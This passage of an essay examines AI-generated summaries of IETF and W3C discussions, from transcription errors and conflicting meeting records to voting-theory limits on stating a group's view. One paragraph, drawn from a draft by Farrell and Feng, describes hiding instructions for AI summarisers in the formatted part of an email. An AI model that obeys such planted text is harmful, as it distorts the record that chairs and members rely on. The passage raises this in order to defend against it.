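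Rescorla thinks the results are reasonable, but some errors recur. The model misspells names, confuses speakers (it mistook Rich Salz for Rescorla) and sometimes reports consensus where no chair declared any. He and Nottingham reworded the prompt to stop the false reports of consensus but were not satisfied with the results. The same transcript can yield different minutes on each run, so a prompt that works once on one session may fail the next time or make another session's minutes worse. This is also a reason for caution about ietf-skill, which relies on a similar instruction not to declare consensus, though models have improved since.

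The language model confuses speakers because the transcript it receives has blocks of speech with times but no names. The conferencing system has data on which microphone a voice came from and who is next in the queue, but it leaves this out of the transcript. Rescorla and colleagues asked for the tooling to add each speaker's identity, which would probably help more than revising the prompt again.

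Transcription errors also affect some speakers more than others. Jiménez (2024), in *Automating IETF Insights generation with AI*, built an earlier system that reports on a whole IETF meeting, and dropped transcripts because they did not work for non-native speakers. He used human minutes, agendas, drafts and attendance lists instead. If speech recognition garbles some members' speech more than others', the summary will be based on a less accurate record of their positions.

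### Two records of one AIPREF session

The AIPREF group is drawing up a vocabulary that websites can use to state how AI developers may use their content, and the terms have changed repeatedly. The group met for 25 minutes at IETF 125 on 16 March 2026. Its site has both an AI-generated *Session Summary* (IETF, 2026) and minutes taken by a person (IETF, 2026). The summary does not include the tool's name, but its headings match those in Rescorla's prompt.

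| Matter | AI-generated summary | Human minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | IETF 119 | IETF 125 |
| Categories of use cases | Training, use and *presentation* | Training, use and *preferences* |
| Kinds of preference that may offer a way forward | Purpose-based or display-based | Purpose-based and use-based |
| Zurich proposal on AI output | "Fell apart under scrutiny" | "Seemed promising", "has been criticised since" |
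| State of the drafts | Martin Thompson, editor: largely stable | Richard Barnes: not a lot has changed |
| What Benjamin Curtis raised | An IEEE standard for user preferences, including cookie banners | The charter and "the specifics of the AI press" |
| Replies to Curtis | Nottingham and Thompson: relevant, but "fraught" | Nottingham: some of it could fit, but "a bit of a minefield"; Martin: interested |
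| Action items | Two | None |

The summary gives the wrong meeting number, since IETF 119 took place in 2024. Its title contains only a date and a time, so the model probably supplied the number itself. The summary also misspells Martin Thomson's name as "Martin Thompson", which Rescorla gives as an example of his generator's errors. Anyone in the group would know who was meant, but a program that counts supporters by name could count him as two people.

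The minutes list "preferences" as one of three categories of use where the summary has "presentation", and the minutes are probably wrong. A group whose subject is preferences is unlikely to make "preferences" one category of use, and "presentation" fits the summary's later remark about display-based preferences. The minutes also show that the line about categories was written during a Wi-Fi outage. "AI press" is presumably a slip for AIPREF. The recording or the group's wiki page would settle both points.

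The difference over the Zurich proposal matters more to its supporters. The minutes report criticism, which they can still answer, but the summary says the proposal "fell apart", which sounds final. The summary also omits the remark that the proposal had seemed promising. Nottingham may have been as blunt as the summary, and the minute-taker may have softened the wording. Someone who read only one of the two accounts would not know that the other differed.

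Attribution is just as uncertain. Thomson's comment that the drafts were stable and Barnes's that little had changed could be separate remarks or the same remark attributed to two people. In the reply to Curtis, the summary attributes a reservation to both Nottingham and Thomson, while the minutes attribute it to Nottingham alone and record Thomson as saying he is interested in Curtis's work. The model would have turned an expression of interest into a doubt if the minutes were complete, but they plainly are not. They contain nothing else that Thomson said, and they omit the earlier working group last call that, according to the summary, failed to reach consensus. They do include points missing from the summary, such as the worry about assistive technologies for disabled people.

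The two action items were requests for everybody to add use cases to the wiki and to send proposals well before the next meeting. The minutes record Nottingham making similar appeals, but nobody took on a task. Listing the requests under the heading "Decisions and Action Items" makes them look more like something the group agreed.

A notice at the top of the summary warns that it may be inaccurate and refers readers to the minutes as the authoritative record. This is formally correct, but it would mislead a later summariser on at least one point. A model told to prefer the minutes wherever the two differ would correct the meeting number but also copy the minutes' less plausible third category. When two accounts of a meeting conflict on something that matters, someone has to check the recording.

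### W3C's argument over who takes the minutes

At W3C meetings, human scribes traditionally type a condensed version of each remark into a chat channel as the meeting goes on, so speakers can see how the scribe understood them. W3C's policy, *Automated Transcripts*, discourages using speech recognition for minutes, forbids saving the transcripts, and requires the consent of everyone present before the host turns transcription on. Part of the reason is that members sometimes go off the record to explain the background to a position.

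Members of the W3C's accessibility guidelines group debated AI meeting summaries in March 2025. Hidde de Vries (2025) had seen them used in a couple of groups and found that they often missed the point while looking reasonable. He also thought they "normalise" what people say, making an expert's unusual remark sound more like what most people would have said. This would be a serious fault in standards work, where the unusual remark may be the only technical objection. De Vries was replying to Gregg Vanderheiden, who had pointed out that human scribes also misunderstand speakers and sometimes write the exact opposite of what they said. Vanderheiden's larger concern was that tools tend to produce summaries after the meeting, too late for speakers to notice mistakes. He proposed summarising each comment as it is made, in a document that the speaker can correct on the spot.

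Carrie Hall (2025), who is hard of hearing and often ends up as scribe, wrote that she uses AI for summaries and asks the others to fix them because she cannot catch everything. Earlier in the thread, in a reply to Vanderheiden, de Vries wrote that typing is faster for him than checking, since the errors are often too subtle or too plausible to catch. Both are describing the same safeguard, checking the draft, which works only if the people who spoke do it while they still remember what they meant.

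W3C's Advisory Board, which W3C members elect, largely took de Vries's side. In W3C's *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work* (2026), the board warned that leaving scribing entirely to language models risks misattribution, biased attribution, factual errors and longer minutes full of irrelevant detail. It added that manual scribing lets a group reflect on how the room understood a discussion. At least one W3C group had already started to automate scribing. W3C's *Authoring Tools Accessibility Guidelines CG Meeting* (2025) lists "Zoom" as the scribe, and the chair planned to post the transcript for participants to edit. De Vries objected that he would rather appoint a person each week.

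In May 2026, W3C's WCAG2ICT Task Force considered a request to enable transcription and make minutes from the transcripts (*WCAG2ICT Task Force Teleconference*, 2026). Four participants typed their agreement, and the person who had made the request then declared, "Silence is affirmation, so enabling transcription." The next recorded remark from the only other participant, Vanderheiden, was that groups usually can't keep the transcripts after a meeting. The applicable policy asks for everybody's consent, and this remark neither gave nor refused it.

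A human scribe took condensed minutes of that meeting, where the group was deciding whether to leave cross-references in a document. Vanderheiden wanted to keep them but would not stand in the way, and he and everyone else who voted supported the resolution to remove them. The minutes of the discussion record his reasons for keeping the references and two colleagues' objection that they cluttered the document. The list of resolutions at the end contains only the result, so a model that read the list alone would find no disagreement.

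### When a model has written the position

Minutes can at least be checked against a recording, but if a member uses a model to write an email, the email is the record, and nobody else has an original to compare it with.

Stephen Farrell, a computer scientist in Dublin, stopped reading a contribution by Chong Feng to a mailing-list exchange because he recognised the style of AI writing. Feng, an IETF participant who is not a native English speaker, had used AI to express his ideas. *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026), an individual draft from August, sets out both views. In it, Feng says that an AI assistant flags relevant threads for him. He reads the messages himself and decides what he thinks, and only then does the assistant draft his reply in English. He checks whether the draft says what he meant, sometimes over several rounds.

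One problem he has run into is artificial balance, where the model's text hedges between positions although he has taken one, and a reader of the finished message could not tell. The draft lists this risk as drift from the author's position, in which a member forms a view and then accepts text that is more confident, agreeable or hedged. If a member opposes publication unless section 4 is removed, for example, the model might write that the document has clear merits, although section 4 might benefit from further discussion. If the member sends that message, even a faithful summary will record them as a mild supporter with a suggestion. According to the draft, widespread use would also make messages sound alike. A summariser could then more easily merge two objections that rest on different reasons.

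Feng's case for the tools is still strong. Writing precise technical English takes him effort that native speakers don't have to make, and some positions would never reach the list without help. APNIC's *The emerging role of AI in governance discussion* (2026), on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, makes the same argument for regional policy debates. It also reports that attitudes have moved in about two years from a presumption against AI text towards a view that careful use may be a net benefit. Farrell and Feng tentatively recommend forming a position before involving the AI, reviewing its output for fidelity, and being open about how one works. Of these, only the fidelity check, which Feng does habitually, protects the position itself. Readers who know that AI was used can be more careful, but disclosure doesn't show them what the member meant.

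Farrell argues that someone who believes a message is mostly AI output can't be sure of talking to the sender at all, and that the only rational course is to treat it like spam. That would be harmless in most forums, but in the IETF it leaves an unanswered objection in the archive, as in Resnick's example of the ignored warning about congestion. The chair then has to work out whether the group overlooked a technical problem or chose not to reply because it thought the message was AI-generated. Nottingham asked the Vienna meeting whether it would be unprofessional conduct to announce that one is ignoring another participant as a suspected bot, and the IETF has not yet answered.

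In a message to a W3C list, quoted in Karp (2026), Moses Ma reported a small experiment in which about a quarter of the people in the forum could not reliably tell AI text from human writing. People who skip messages they think are AI-written will therefore miss some that a member wrote with care.

### The volume of text

According to Nottingham, AI-generated drafts are flooding IETF groups, participants send voluminous AI-assisted messages, and some bots appear to take part with little or no supervision. Filip Kolarik (2026) made a similar complaint about a W3C list in February, saying that the replies read like synthesised summaries rather than considered positions. In the same month, John Levine (2026) told the IETF's general list in *Re: AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups* that he knew of no general guidelines for using the tools. Bob Hinden liked the idea of making authors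 disclose AI use in drafts, but Levine wrote in the same thread that he expected the people with the worst drafts to lie about it. Rob Wilton defended using AI to write drafts, saying in that discussion that it had produced most of one of his recent drafts, a set of guidelines, and had done a pretty good job.

These are impressions, and nobody in the exchanges estimated the share of AI text. Even without knowing that share, we can see that the totals were large. The IETF's own figures for 2025, as cited in btw.media's *mailing list consensus after the mailing list declines*, are 138,303 list messages from 4,457 people, or about 31 each. The tools change how much readers can infer from a message. Writing a draft or a long reply used to take enough work to show that the author cared about the matter and knew something about it. Nottingham counts this among the old signs that have lost value,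 and he tries to restore some of it in his second set of instructions for models, which allow a model to draft a message but require a person to send it and be able to defend it.

As volume grows, more people also turn to automatic summaries, and fewer people have read the text being summarised. One participant in the debate over Farrell and Feng's draft ran the debate through a model, which produced the verdict that "the discussion is constructive rather than polarised". Farrell and Feng added a winking face when they recorded this verdict.

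Their draft also describes a way to attack such readers. Many emails contain two versions of the same message, one in plain text and one formatted. A participant could put instructions for AI tools in the formatted version only. Someone browsing the mailing-list archive might never see them, but a summariser that reads the whole email might follow them. Reading only the plain-text version would prevent this, but a participant could still use the simpler method of writing the instructions in the open and relying on nobody to read that far.

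## What do the impossibility theorems say about stating a group's view?

A summariser that has read every message in a thread, ignored any planted instructions and recorded each member's position correctly can still go wrong when it writes "The group prefers draft B." Social choice theorists have studied how to combine many views into one for more than two centuries, and their best-known results are proofs that no method has every property one would want. Anyone writing a summary therefore needs to know whether such a sentence describes the members' views or only reflects the choice of method.

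### Three drafts without a favourite

Three members rank three drafts as follows.

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Members 1 and 3 prefer A to B, members 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and members 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Every draft therefore loses to one of the others by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern, a majority cycle, in 1785.

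"The group prefers draft B" is true here if it means only that most members prefer B to C. If it means that B is the group's favourite, it has no basis, because two of the three members prefer A to B. Counting first places doesn't help, since each draft has one. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same three rankings, held by different members, so no procedure that treats all members alike and all drafts alike can single out one draft.

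The order of the questions can still produce a favourite. If the chair first asks the group to choose between drafts A and B and then sets the winner against C, the group ends with C. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with A and C leads to B, so the draft that enters last always wins. Someone who summarises the thread in date order and reports the last comparison as the outcome will mistake an effect of the chair's ordering for the group's preference.

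Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that neither majority voting nor any rule that might replace it can meet five conditions at once when there are three or more options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their standard form.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible combination of rankings |
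| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle |
| Weak Pareto | If every member strictly prefers one option to another, so does the result |
| Nondictatorship | There is no member whose strict preferences the result always follows |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The result for any two options depends only on how members rank those two |

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Comparing options in pairs by majority fails only the social ordering condition. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) generalises this failure, noting that any rule that keeps unanimity, independence and nondictatorship will produce a cycle for some combination of rankings.

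Independence is the least obvious of the five. Of the nine members from the first section, four rank the designs A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A. A leads B by four first places to three. If the two who put C first move it below B after a discussion, B leads A by five to four, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. A summary that ranked the designs by first places would therefore reverse its statement about A and B because of what two people think of C. Independence rules this out, but it also rules out using information that many people would consider relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Gerry Mackie's objection that a third candidate who is actually on the ballot is not irrelevant in any ordinary sense.

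One way round Arrow's theorem resembles consensus. It keeps his other conditions but relaxes social ordering so that only the group's strict preferences must be transitive. If the group prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C, but its ties need not follow this pattern. Allan Gibbard proved that the only rules left are oligarchies, in which the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone in a certain set of members does, and never when anyone in that set strictly prefers the other option. If the set includes everybody, each member has a veto, and in the three-draft example the group has no preference between any two drafts. Standards bodies could not get much work done this way, but a summariser does not have to reach a decision and can truthfully write that the members do not unanimously prefer any draft to another.

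### How often should a summariser expect a cycle?

Lupia and McCubbins argue in *Lost in Translation* that Arrow proved only that each rule must break one of his conditions for at least one combination of preferences, and nothing about how often this happens. They are replying to people who concluded from Arrow's theorem that groups have no views at all. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, for example, argued in 1992 that "legislative intent" contradicts itself, because a legislature is many people and their preferences may cycle.

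Three members can each rank three drafts in six ways, which makes 216 combinations, and only 12 of them produce a majority cycle. Cycles become more likely as options are added. If members ranked at random, the chance of at least one cycle would approach certainty as the number of options grew, according to a bound in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025). But a cycle need not affect the top option. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) points out that three options can form a cycle while a fourth beats them all.

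Real preferences are also far from random. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* cites a 2024 study by Andrew Myers, who runs an online polling service. Among non-political polls with at least 10 votes, 83 percent had a Condorcet winner, an option that beat every other in pairwise comparisons, as did 98.8 percent of those with at least 300. Some of the remaining polls may have had ties at the top instead of cycles. *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners* reports a consistent majority ranking in six of seven election data sets. The University of Chicago Center for Effective Government concludes that virtually all real-world elections have a Condorcet winner. None of this evidence comes from standards bodies, and a working group with thirty active participants is closer in size to Myers's small polls than to a public election.

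In 1948 Duncan Black found one reason why cycles are rare. Suppose three drafts require a device to work down to −10, −20 and −40 degrees, and each member has an ideal limit and likes a draft less the further it lies from that limit on either side. With an odd number of members, majority comparisons then always produce a ranking, and the top draft is the favourite of the member whose ideal limit is the median. The nine members above fit this pattern, because nobody ranks B last, and B wins both of its comparisons. Some evidence suggests discussion can move a group towards this pattern even when it changes few people's favourites. But standards disputes often involve several issues at once, such as security, cost and compatibility with existing products, so the drafts may not lie along a single line.

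If members' rankings are known, a summariser should therefore check the pairwise comparisons before naming a favourite. Usually there will be a favourite. Missing comparisons are a more common obstacle than cycles. Members have commented on one or two drafts and never compared the rest, so nobody knows whether there is a cycle.

### When the reasons point one way and the decision the other

Members of a standards body also argue about questions that depend on one another. Suppose a group will publish a text only if it is both secure enough and in demand.

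| Member | Secure enough? | In demand? | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers are not. Two of three accept that the text is secure enough, and two of three accept that it is in demand, but two of three reject publication, even though it follows from those two answers. Legal scholars discovered the problem in courts with several judges, where one majority can find that a contract existed, another that the defendant's conduct would have breached it, and a third that the defendant is not liable.

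This is the discursive dilemma, and List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that it extends beyond majority voting. They require a rule to accept any combination of consistent individual judgments (universal domain), give no member special weight (anonymity), and treat every proposition the same way, so that the group's judgment on each depends only on who accepts it (systematicity). The group's judgments must settle every question, not contradict one another, and include whatever follows from them. No rule can meet all these conditions if the list contains two independent propositions, their conjunction and the negation of that conjunction.

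The table is enough to prove the theorem for three members. "Secure enough", "in demand" and "do not publish" each have the support of two members, so a rule that treats members alike and propositions alike must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is contradictory, and so is rejecting them, because the group would then be committed to publishing a text that is neither secure enough nor in demand. The proof extends to larger odd-sized groups by adding pairs of members, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both, since each pair adds one supporter to each proposition. In an even-sized group, half the members can accept a proposition while the other half accept its negation, so the rule must accept both or reject both, and either result is contradictory.

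Each reason for a decision can have majority support even when every member opposes the decision. List and Pettit describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the purchase, although two of the three accept each condition. Similarly, if a standards group required its texts to be secure, in demand and clearly written, a summary could report majority agreement on all three points even though every member opposed publication.

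A summary can follow either the premises or the conclusion. In the publication example, a premise-based summary would read, "Most members consider the text secure enough, and most see demand for it." A reader would infer that the group wants to publish. A conclusion-based summary would read, "One member supports publication and two oppose it." That reports the positions on publication accurately, but a reader might assume that the two opponents share an objection, when they disagree about both security and demand. Fixing the security problem would satisfy member 3 but leave member 2's objection about demand unresolved.

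The logic does not determine which summary is right. A group can vote on premises and accept what follows, but List and Pettit point out that propositions do not come marked as premises. One member may oppose publication because the text seems insecure, while another may set a higher bar for "secure enough" because they already oppose publication. In an ISO ballot, national bodies vote on the conclusion, since they vote on the whole draft. An IETF chair works through the objections, which is closer to a premise-based method, except that member 3's doubt about security needs an answer even though the other two members do not share it.

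A high threshold can also prevent contradictions, but it leaves questions open. With three linked propositions, a rule that accepts only what more than two-thirds of the members accept will always give consistent results. "At least two-thirds", the wording ISO and IEC use for ballots, would not be enough, because exactly two-thirds of the members in the table support each of the three incompatible statements. ISO avoids the problem by putting only one question on each ballot. Under the stricter threshold, the group in the table has no collective view on any of the propositions, which is a fair description of the group but would be useless as a decision.

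### The list of issues can settle the answer

A majority vote on the premises can give a different result from a majority vote on the conclusion, so whoever chooses the questions has some control over the result. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, gives the example of a central bank whose chair wants the board to predict inflation, although two of its three members do not expect any. The chair replaces the question with two others: whether the economy will grow, and whether growth would bring inflation. Member 1 answers yes to both. Member 2 expects no growth but agrees that growth would bring inflation. Member 3 expects growth without inflation. Both questions pass two to one, and together the answers imply that there will be inflation.

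The same substitution changes the result in the publication example. If the list of issues includes "Should we publish?", the summary reports a majority against publishing. If the list contains only security and demand, the summary implies a majority in favour, although no member has changed position and every figure is correct.

Dietrich shows how hard it is to design a rule under which the choice of list never reverses the group's judgments. To protect the judgments that the group makes explicitly, the rule has to decide each proposition on members' views of that proposition alone. To protect implied judgments as well, for any list with more than one issue, the rule must follow a single member or give the same answer whatever the members think. Questions about where to draw a line on one scale, such as whether a timeout should be at most 5, 10 or 30 seconds, are an exception. Majority answers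 to these cannot contradict one another, and they respect every unanimous view, including those that the answers only imply.

Language models often draw up the list of issues themselves. A request for "the main issues and where the group stands on each" leaves the model to decide what counts as an issue before it reports any positions. Even without any intent to manipulate, a model that looks for technical topics may list key reuse, wording and motivation but omit whether the document should exist, as the TLS chairs' three points did in March 2026. Including the decision itself in the list guards against the simplest form of this problem. But reporting the table by columns, one issue at a time, would still conceal which members hold which combinations of views. Reporting it by rows, one member at a time, solves that: "Member 2 sees no demand; member 3 doubts the security; member 1 has neither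 objection." This takes no more space than the majority figures, and a reader can work out both majorities from it.

### What rankings leave out

So far the members have only ranked options or answered yes or no. Suppose 100 members choose between drafts A and B. Fifty-one slightly prefer A, while the other 49 can use only B. We can give each member one unit of benefit to divide between the drafts.

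| Members | Benefit from A, each | Benefit from B, each |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| 49 | 0 | 1 |
| Total for all 100 | 25.5 | 74.5 |

Majority rule picks A, although B would produce about 2.9 times as much benefit. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) defines a rule's distortion as the total benefit of the best option divided by that of the option the rule picks, taken at its highest over all possible cases. Majority rule's distortion is therefore at least about 2.9, and with two options it is exactly 3. At least half the members vote for the winner, and each of them gets at least 0.5 from it, so the winner provides at least a quarter of the two options' combined benefit. The loser provides at most three-quarters, and an evenly split group can reach that limit.

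The limit rises quickly with the number of options. If the rule picks whichever of *m* drafts has the most first places, the winner may be the first choice of only one member in *m*, and each of those members may get only 1/*m* from it. The loss can therefore grow with the square of *m*. Anshelevich and colleagues report that no rule that uses only rankings and involves no chance can improve on that rate. But some rules guarantee a ratio of at most 3, however many options there are, if members and options can be placed in a common space where members prefer whatever lies closer to them. The ratio then compares total distances.

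These calculations assume that we can add one member's benefit to another's. Arrow thought this made no sense, and the figures in the table depend on giving every member the same single unit. A company that would have to recall a product may have far more at stake than an individual who dislikes a field name, or it may merely describe its stake more dramatically. The totals are therefore weak grounds for overruling 51 people, though much better grounds for objecting to the sentence "A majority prefers A", which is accurate but omits that half the group barely cares and the other half cannot use the result.

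Members' messages often contain the missing information about strength of preference. "Slightly prefer A", "could live with either" and "cannot implement A" differ in strength, but those differences are lost when a summariser sorts people into "for" and "against". W3C's Formal Objection similarly distinguishes rejecting a decision from preferring another. Asking members how strongly they feel also helps, and *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019) examines how such questions can reduce distortion. Quoting a member's own words about how much the matter counts, with the reason given, preserves more than a numerical score would, since a chair can check the reason, such as whether an implementation really would fail.

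A rule that responds to strength of preference gives members a reason to exaggerate it, but rules that use only rankings have a similar weakness. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule always picks one winner and at least three options can win, then either one member always gets the result they want or a member can sometimes do better by reporting a false ranking. Among the nine members, for example, A wins with four votes if the option with the most first places wins. The two who favour C like A least, so they can rank B first instead, and B then wins by five to four. Like Arrow's theorem, this one shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

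### What a report of positions escapes

A report that lists what each member holds avoids most of these difficulties because it does not aggregate their views. "Members 1 and 3 prefer A to B; members 1 and 2 prefer B to C; members 2 and 3 prefer C to A" is complete and true, and it states no collective ranking that could be cyclic. A report can also include both "secure enough" and "not secure enough" without contradiction, since it attributes them to different people. Neither Arrow's theorem nor List and Pettit's is a reason to doubt that such a report can be accurate.

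A chair's declaration of rough consensus falls outside Arrow's theorem for a different reason. It depends on the members' arguments as well as their rankings, so it is not an aggregation rule in Arrow's sense. If two working groups had identical rankings but one had left an objection unanswered, the chair could rightly declare consensus only in the other. The chair is therefore responsible for weighing the arguments, and "this is what the group prefers" would misdescribe the grounds for the decision.

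But a full list is often too long to be useful. A dispute with thirty participants and a dozen objections has to fit into the paragraph an area director reads, so somebody must choose what to leave out. If the choice depends on what members hold, it again follows a rule that turns their positions into one result for the whole group. Social choice theorists study this problem as the election of a committee, in which the members are the voters and the statements are the candidates.

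*Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (Peters, 2021) shows that reporting the most widely held points can leave out a large minority. Suppose a report has room for three statements, and five members of a group accept *a*, *b* and *c* while the other four accept only *d*. The report would include *a*, *b* and *c* and omit the only statement those four members accept. Each included statement would be accurate and have majority support, but a reader would think the group was united.

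### Near-copies

The result is worse if *a*, *b* and *c* are three wordings of one point, because the whole report then repeats that point. Voting theorists call a set of options clones if no member ranks any other option between them. A rule is independent of clones, a condition Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, if adding or removing a clone changes neither whether an option from the set wins nor which options outside it win. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) note in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* that clones are easy to create when the options are drafts of a text. In their example, twelve voters rank four options, of which A1 and A2 are clones.

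| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A1, A2, B, C |
| 2 | A2, A1, B, C |
| 4 | B, C, A2, A1 |
| 3 | C, A2, A1, B |

B wins with four votes if only first places count. Without A2, its two supporters would move to A1, which would win with five. Proposing a near-copy of A1 therefore makes A1 lose. The single transferable vote avoids this by repeatedly removing the option with the fewest first places and passing those votes to each voter's next choice. It removes A2, then C, then B, and A1 wins whether or not A2 was on the list.

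Independence of clones has two gaps that matter for standards. First, it covers which set of near-copies wins but not which copy within that set. In the example, A1 wins although nine of the twelve prefer A2. If A1 says a device "must" refuse an old protocol and A2 says it "should", implementers will care a great deal about the difference. Berker and colleagues therefore study a stricter condition, composition consistency, which requires the rule to pick the best option within the best set. Second, independence of clones limits the effect of duplicate options but not of duplicate supporters, so it would not help a chair facing a hundred recruits.

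Under this definition, whether options are clones depends only on how members rank them, not on their wording. Two drafts that differ by one word are not clones if any member ranks a third draft between them, while drafts with hardly a sentence in common may be clones. A model that groups statements by textual similarity can therefore merge positions that members regard as opposed, a weakness it would share with the 3GPP study's similarity scores.

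### Fair shares and honest reports

One way to represent the four omitted members is to give large groups a share of the places. Proportional approval voting does this by giving diminishing credit for each further statement on a slate that a member accepts. The first counts 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, and the rule picks the slate with the highest total. In the nine-member example, *a*, *b* and *c* together score 5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about 9.2. Replacing *c* with *d* raises the total to 11.5, with 5 × (1 + 1/2) from one group and 4 from the other, so *d* gets a place.

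Members can exploit this by understating what they accept. Peters gives an example with five voters and three places, in which three voters accept *a*, *b* and *c*, and two accept *a*, *b* and *d*. The rule selects *a*, *b* and *c*. If one of the two claims to accept only *d*, the rule selects *a*, *b* and *d* instead, and that voter gets all three statements they really accept. The false claim works because it makes the voter appear to have been left out, while the other voters' support is still enough to select *a* and *b*.

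Peters's theorem (2018) shows that no rule for choosing a slate of statements can be both proportional and strategyproof. This version of the theorem applies when the slate has at least three places, there are more candidate statements than places, and the number of voters is a multiple of the number of places. It assumes only weak forms of both properties. Proportionality requires only that, when voters fall into separate blocs, a bloc that accepts a single statement and is large enough to deserve one place gets that statement. This is much weaker than justified representation, which guarantees that no cohesive group of that size is left wholly unrepresented. Strategyproofness requires only that nobody gains by hiding some of the statements they accept. A later correction added the mild requirement that the rule never select a statement nobody accepts.

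A computer search found the core of the proof, for three voters, four candidates and three places, and Peters turned it into an argument short enough to check by hand. The condition on the number of voters can't simply be dropped, because the search also found rules that satisfy both requirements for some small groups of other sizes. Under a slightly stronger form of proportionality, the two requirements conflict for every sufficiently large group.

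Counting the most widely held points is strategyproof in this sense, so a summariser has to choose between that rule, which can leave four members in nine unrepresented, and a proportional rule, which rewards members for understating their agreement. The proportional rule is the better choice for a single summary of an old thread, because the people who wrote the messages could not have known which rule would be applied. Strategic understatement is a greater risk when a group runs the same tool every week and its members have learned what gets a point into the report.

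## How can a short list of statements represent every sizeable group?

The rules described so far choose a slate from statements that somebody has already written. A summariser can also write new ones, such as "Adopt the draft, but only with a warning about key reuse". The candidates in the committee election are then all the statements that anyone could write about the draft. Nobody can list these candidates or put them all to a vote, so a guarantee about the slate has to cover statements that nobody has thought of yet.

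### The size of group that earns a place

Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, proposed the basic guarantee. Suppose there are *n* members and the slate has room for *k* statements. The slate provides justified representation unless some group of members meets all three of these conditions:

- The group has at least *n*/*k* members.
- At least one possible statement is acceptable to everyone in the group.
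- Nobody in the group accepts any statement on the slate.

The threshold is *n*/*k* because sharing *k* places equally among *n* members gives one place to every *n*/*k* members. It could not be much lower, because thirty members might form six separate groups of five, each with its own statement, and a slate of five statements could not include all six.

A simple procedure always finds a suitable slate. It picks the statement that the most members accept, sets aside everyone who accepts it, and repeats with the remaining members until the slate is full. Suppose a group of *n*/*k* members with a statement in common were still left at the end. Their statement was available in every round, so each statement picked must have satisfied at least *n*/*k* new members. The *k* rounds would then have satisfied all *n* members, which contradicts the assumption that some were left.

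### The quota in the ML-KEM adoption call

Wouters's evaluation for the IETF (2025) put 23 of the 30 participants in the ML-KEM adoption call in favour and 6 against. With five statements, the quota is 30/5 = 6 participants. If all six opponents accept a statement such as "The group should not adopt this draft", and none of them accepts anything else on the slate, justified representation requires the slate to include that statement. With four statements, the quota is 7.5, so six opponents are too few to guarantee this. The slate may still include their view, but four statements in favour of adoption would also provide justified representation.

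Whether the opposition is guaranteed a place therefore depends on the number of statements in the summary. If a chair asks a model for "the four main positions" instead of five, the opposition loses that guarantee, and the chair probably won't notice.

Small changes in the record matter too. If one of the six opponents had given up, as Rich Salz did in a later call, the other five would have been too few for a place on a slate of five. Aziz and colleagues note that their proofs also work with the Droop quota, a slightly lower threshold. For 30 members, it is 6 with five statements and 7 with four, so the six opponents would still get a place on a slate of five but not on a slate of four. But if Thomas Bellebaum, whom Wouters wrongly listed as ambivalent, counts as an opponent, there are seven, enough for a place on a slate of four under the Droop quota.

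The result also depends on how specific the statements are. Suppose, for illustration, that three of the six opponents want to keep the elliptic curve in case ML-KEM fails, two think an RFC would look like approval, and one thinks the draft violates the charter. On a slate of five statements, none of these reasons has enough support for a place, although "do not adopt" does. The chair would learn that some members oppose adoption but not why.

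| Statements on the slate | Members needed for a claim | Opposing statements with enough support |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | None |
| 5 | 6 | "Do not adopt" |
| 10 | 3 | Also the reason about ML-KEM failing |
| 15 | 2 | Also the reason about apparent approval |
| 30 | 1 | Also the reason about the charter |

A reason held by only one member is entitled to a place on the slate only if the slate has as many statements as there are members, and a slate that long would hardly be a summary.

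### A stronger guarantee

Justified representation is a weak requirement, because it is met for a group as soon as one member accepts any statement on the slate. If all 30 participants in the adoption call would accept "Do not mark standalone ML-KEM as recommended", a slate that includes this statement provides justified representation whatever the other four statements are, even if they all favour adoption.

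The guarantee also permits lopsided slates. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, give an example with three members and a slate of three statements. Two members accept one pair of statements, and the third accepts another pair. A slate with one statement from the first pair and both from the second provides justified representation, although it gives a third of the group two-thirds of the slate.

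One remedy is to let larger groups claim more places. Under *extended* justified representation, if a group is at least three times the quota and its members agree on three statements, at least one member must accept three statements on the slate. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness in Committee Voting* (2023) notes that a slate with this property always exists. In the adoption call, the 23 supporters could claim three of the five places if enough of them agreed on three statements.

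Fish and colleagues object that extended justified representation favours vague statements. In their example, there are two members and the list has room for two statements. Each member has a precise statement that they rate 3 and the other rates 0, and both members rate two vaguer statements 2. The vague pair gives each member a total of 4 and the precise pair gives each only 3, so extended justified representation rules out the precise pair. Yet the precise pair is plainly better for a reader who wants to know what the two members think.

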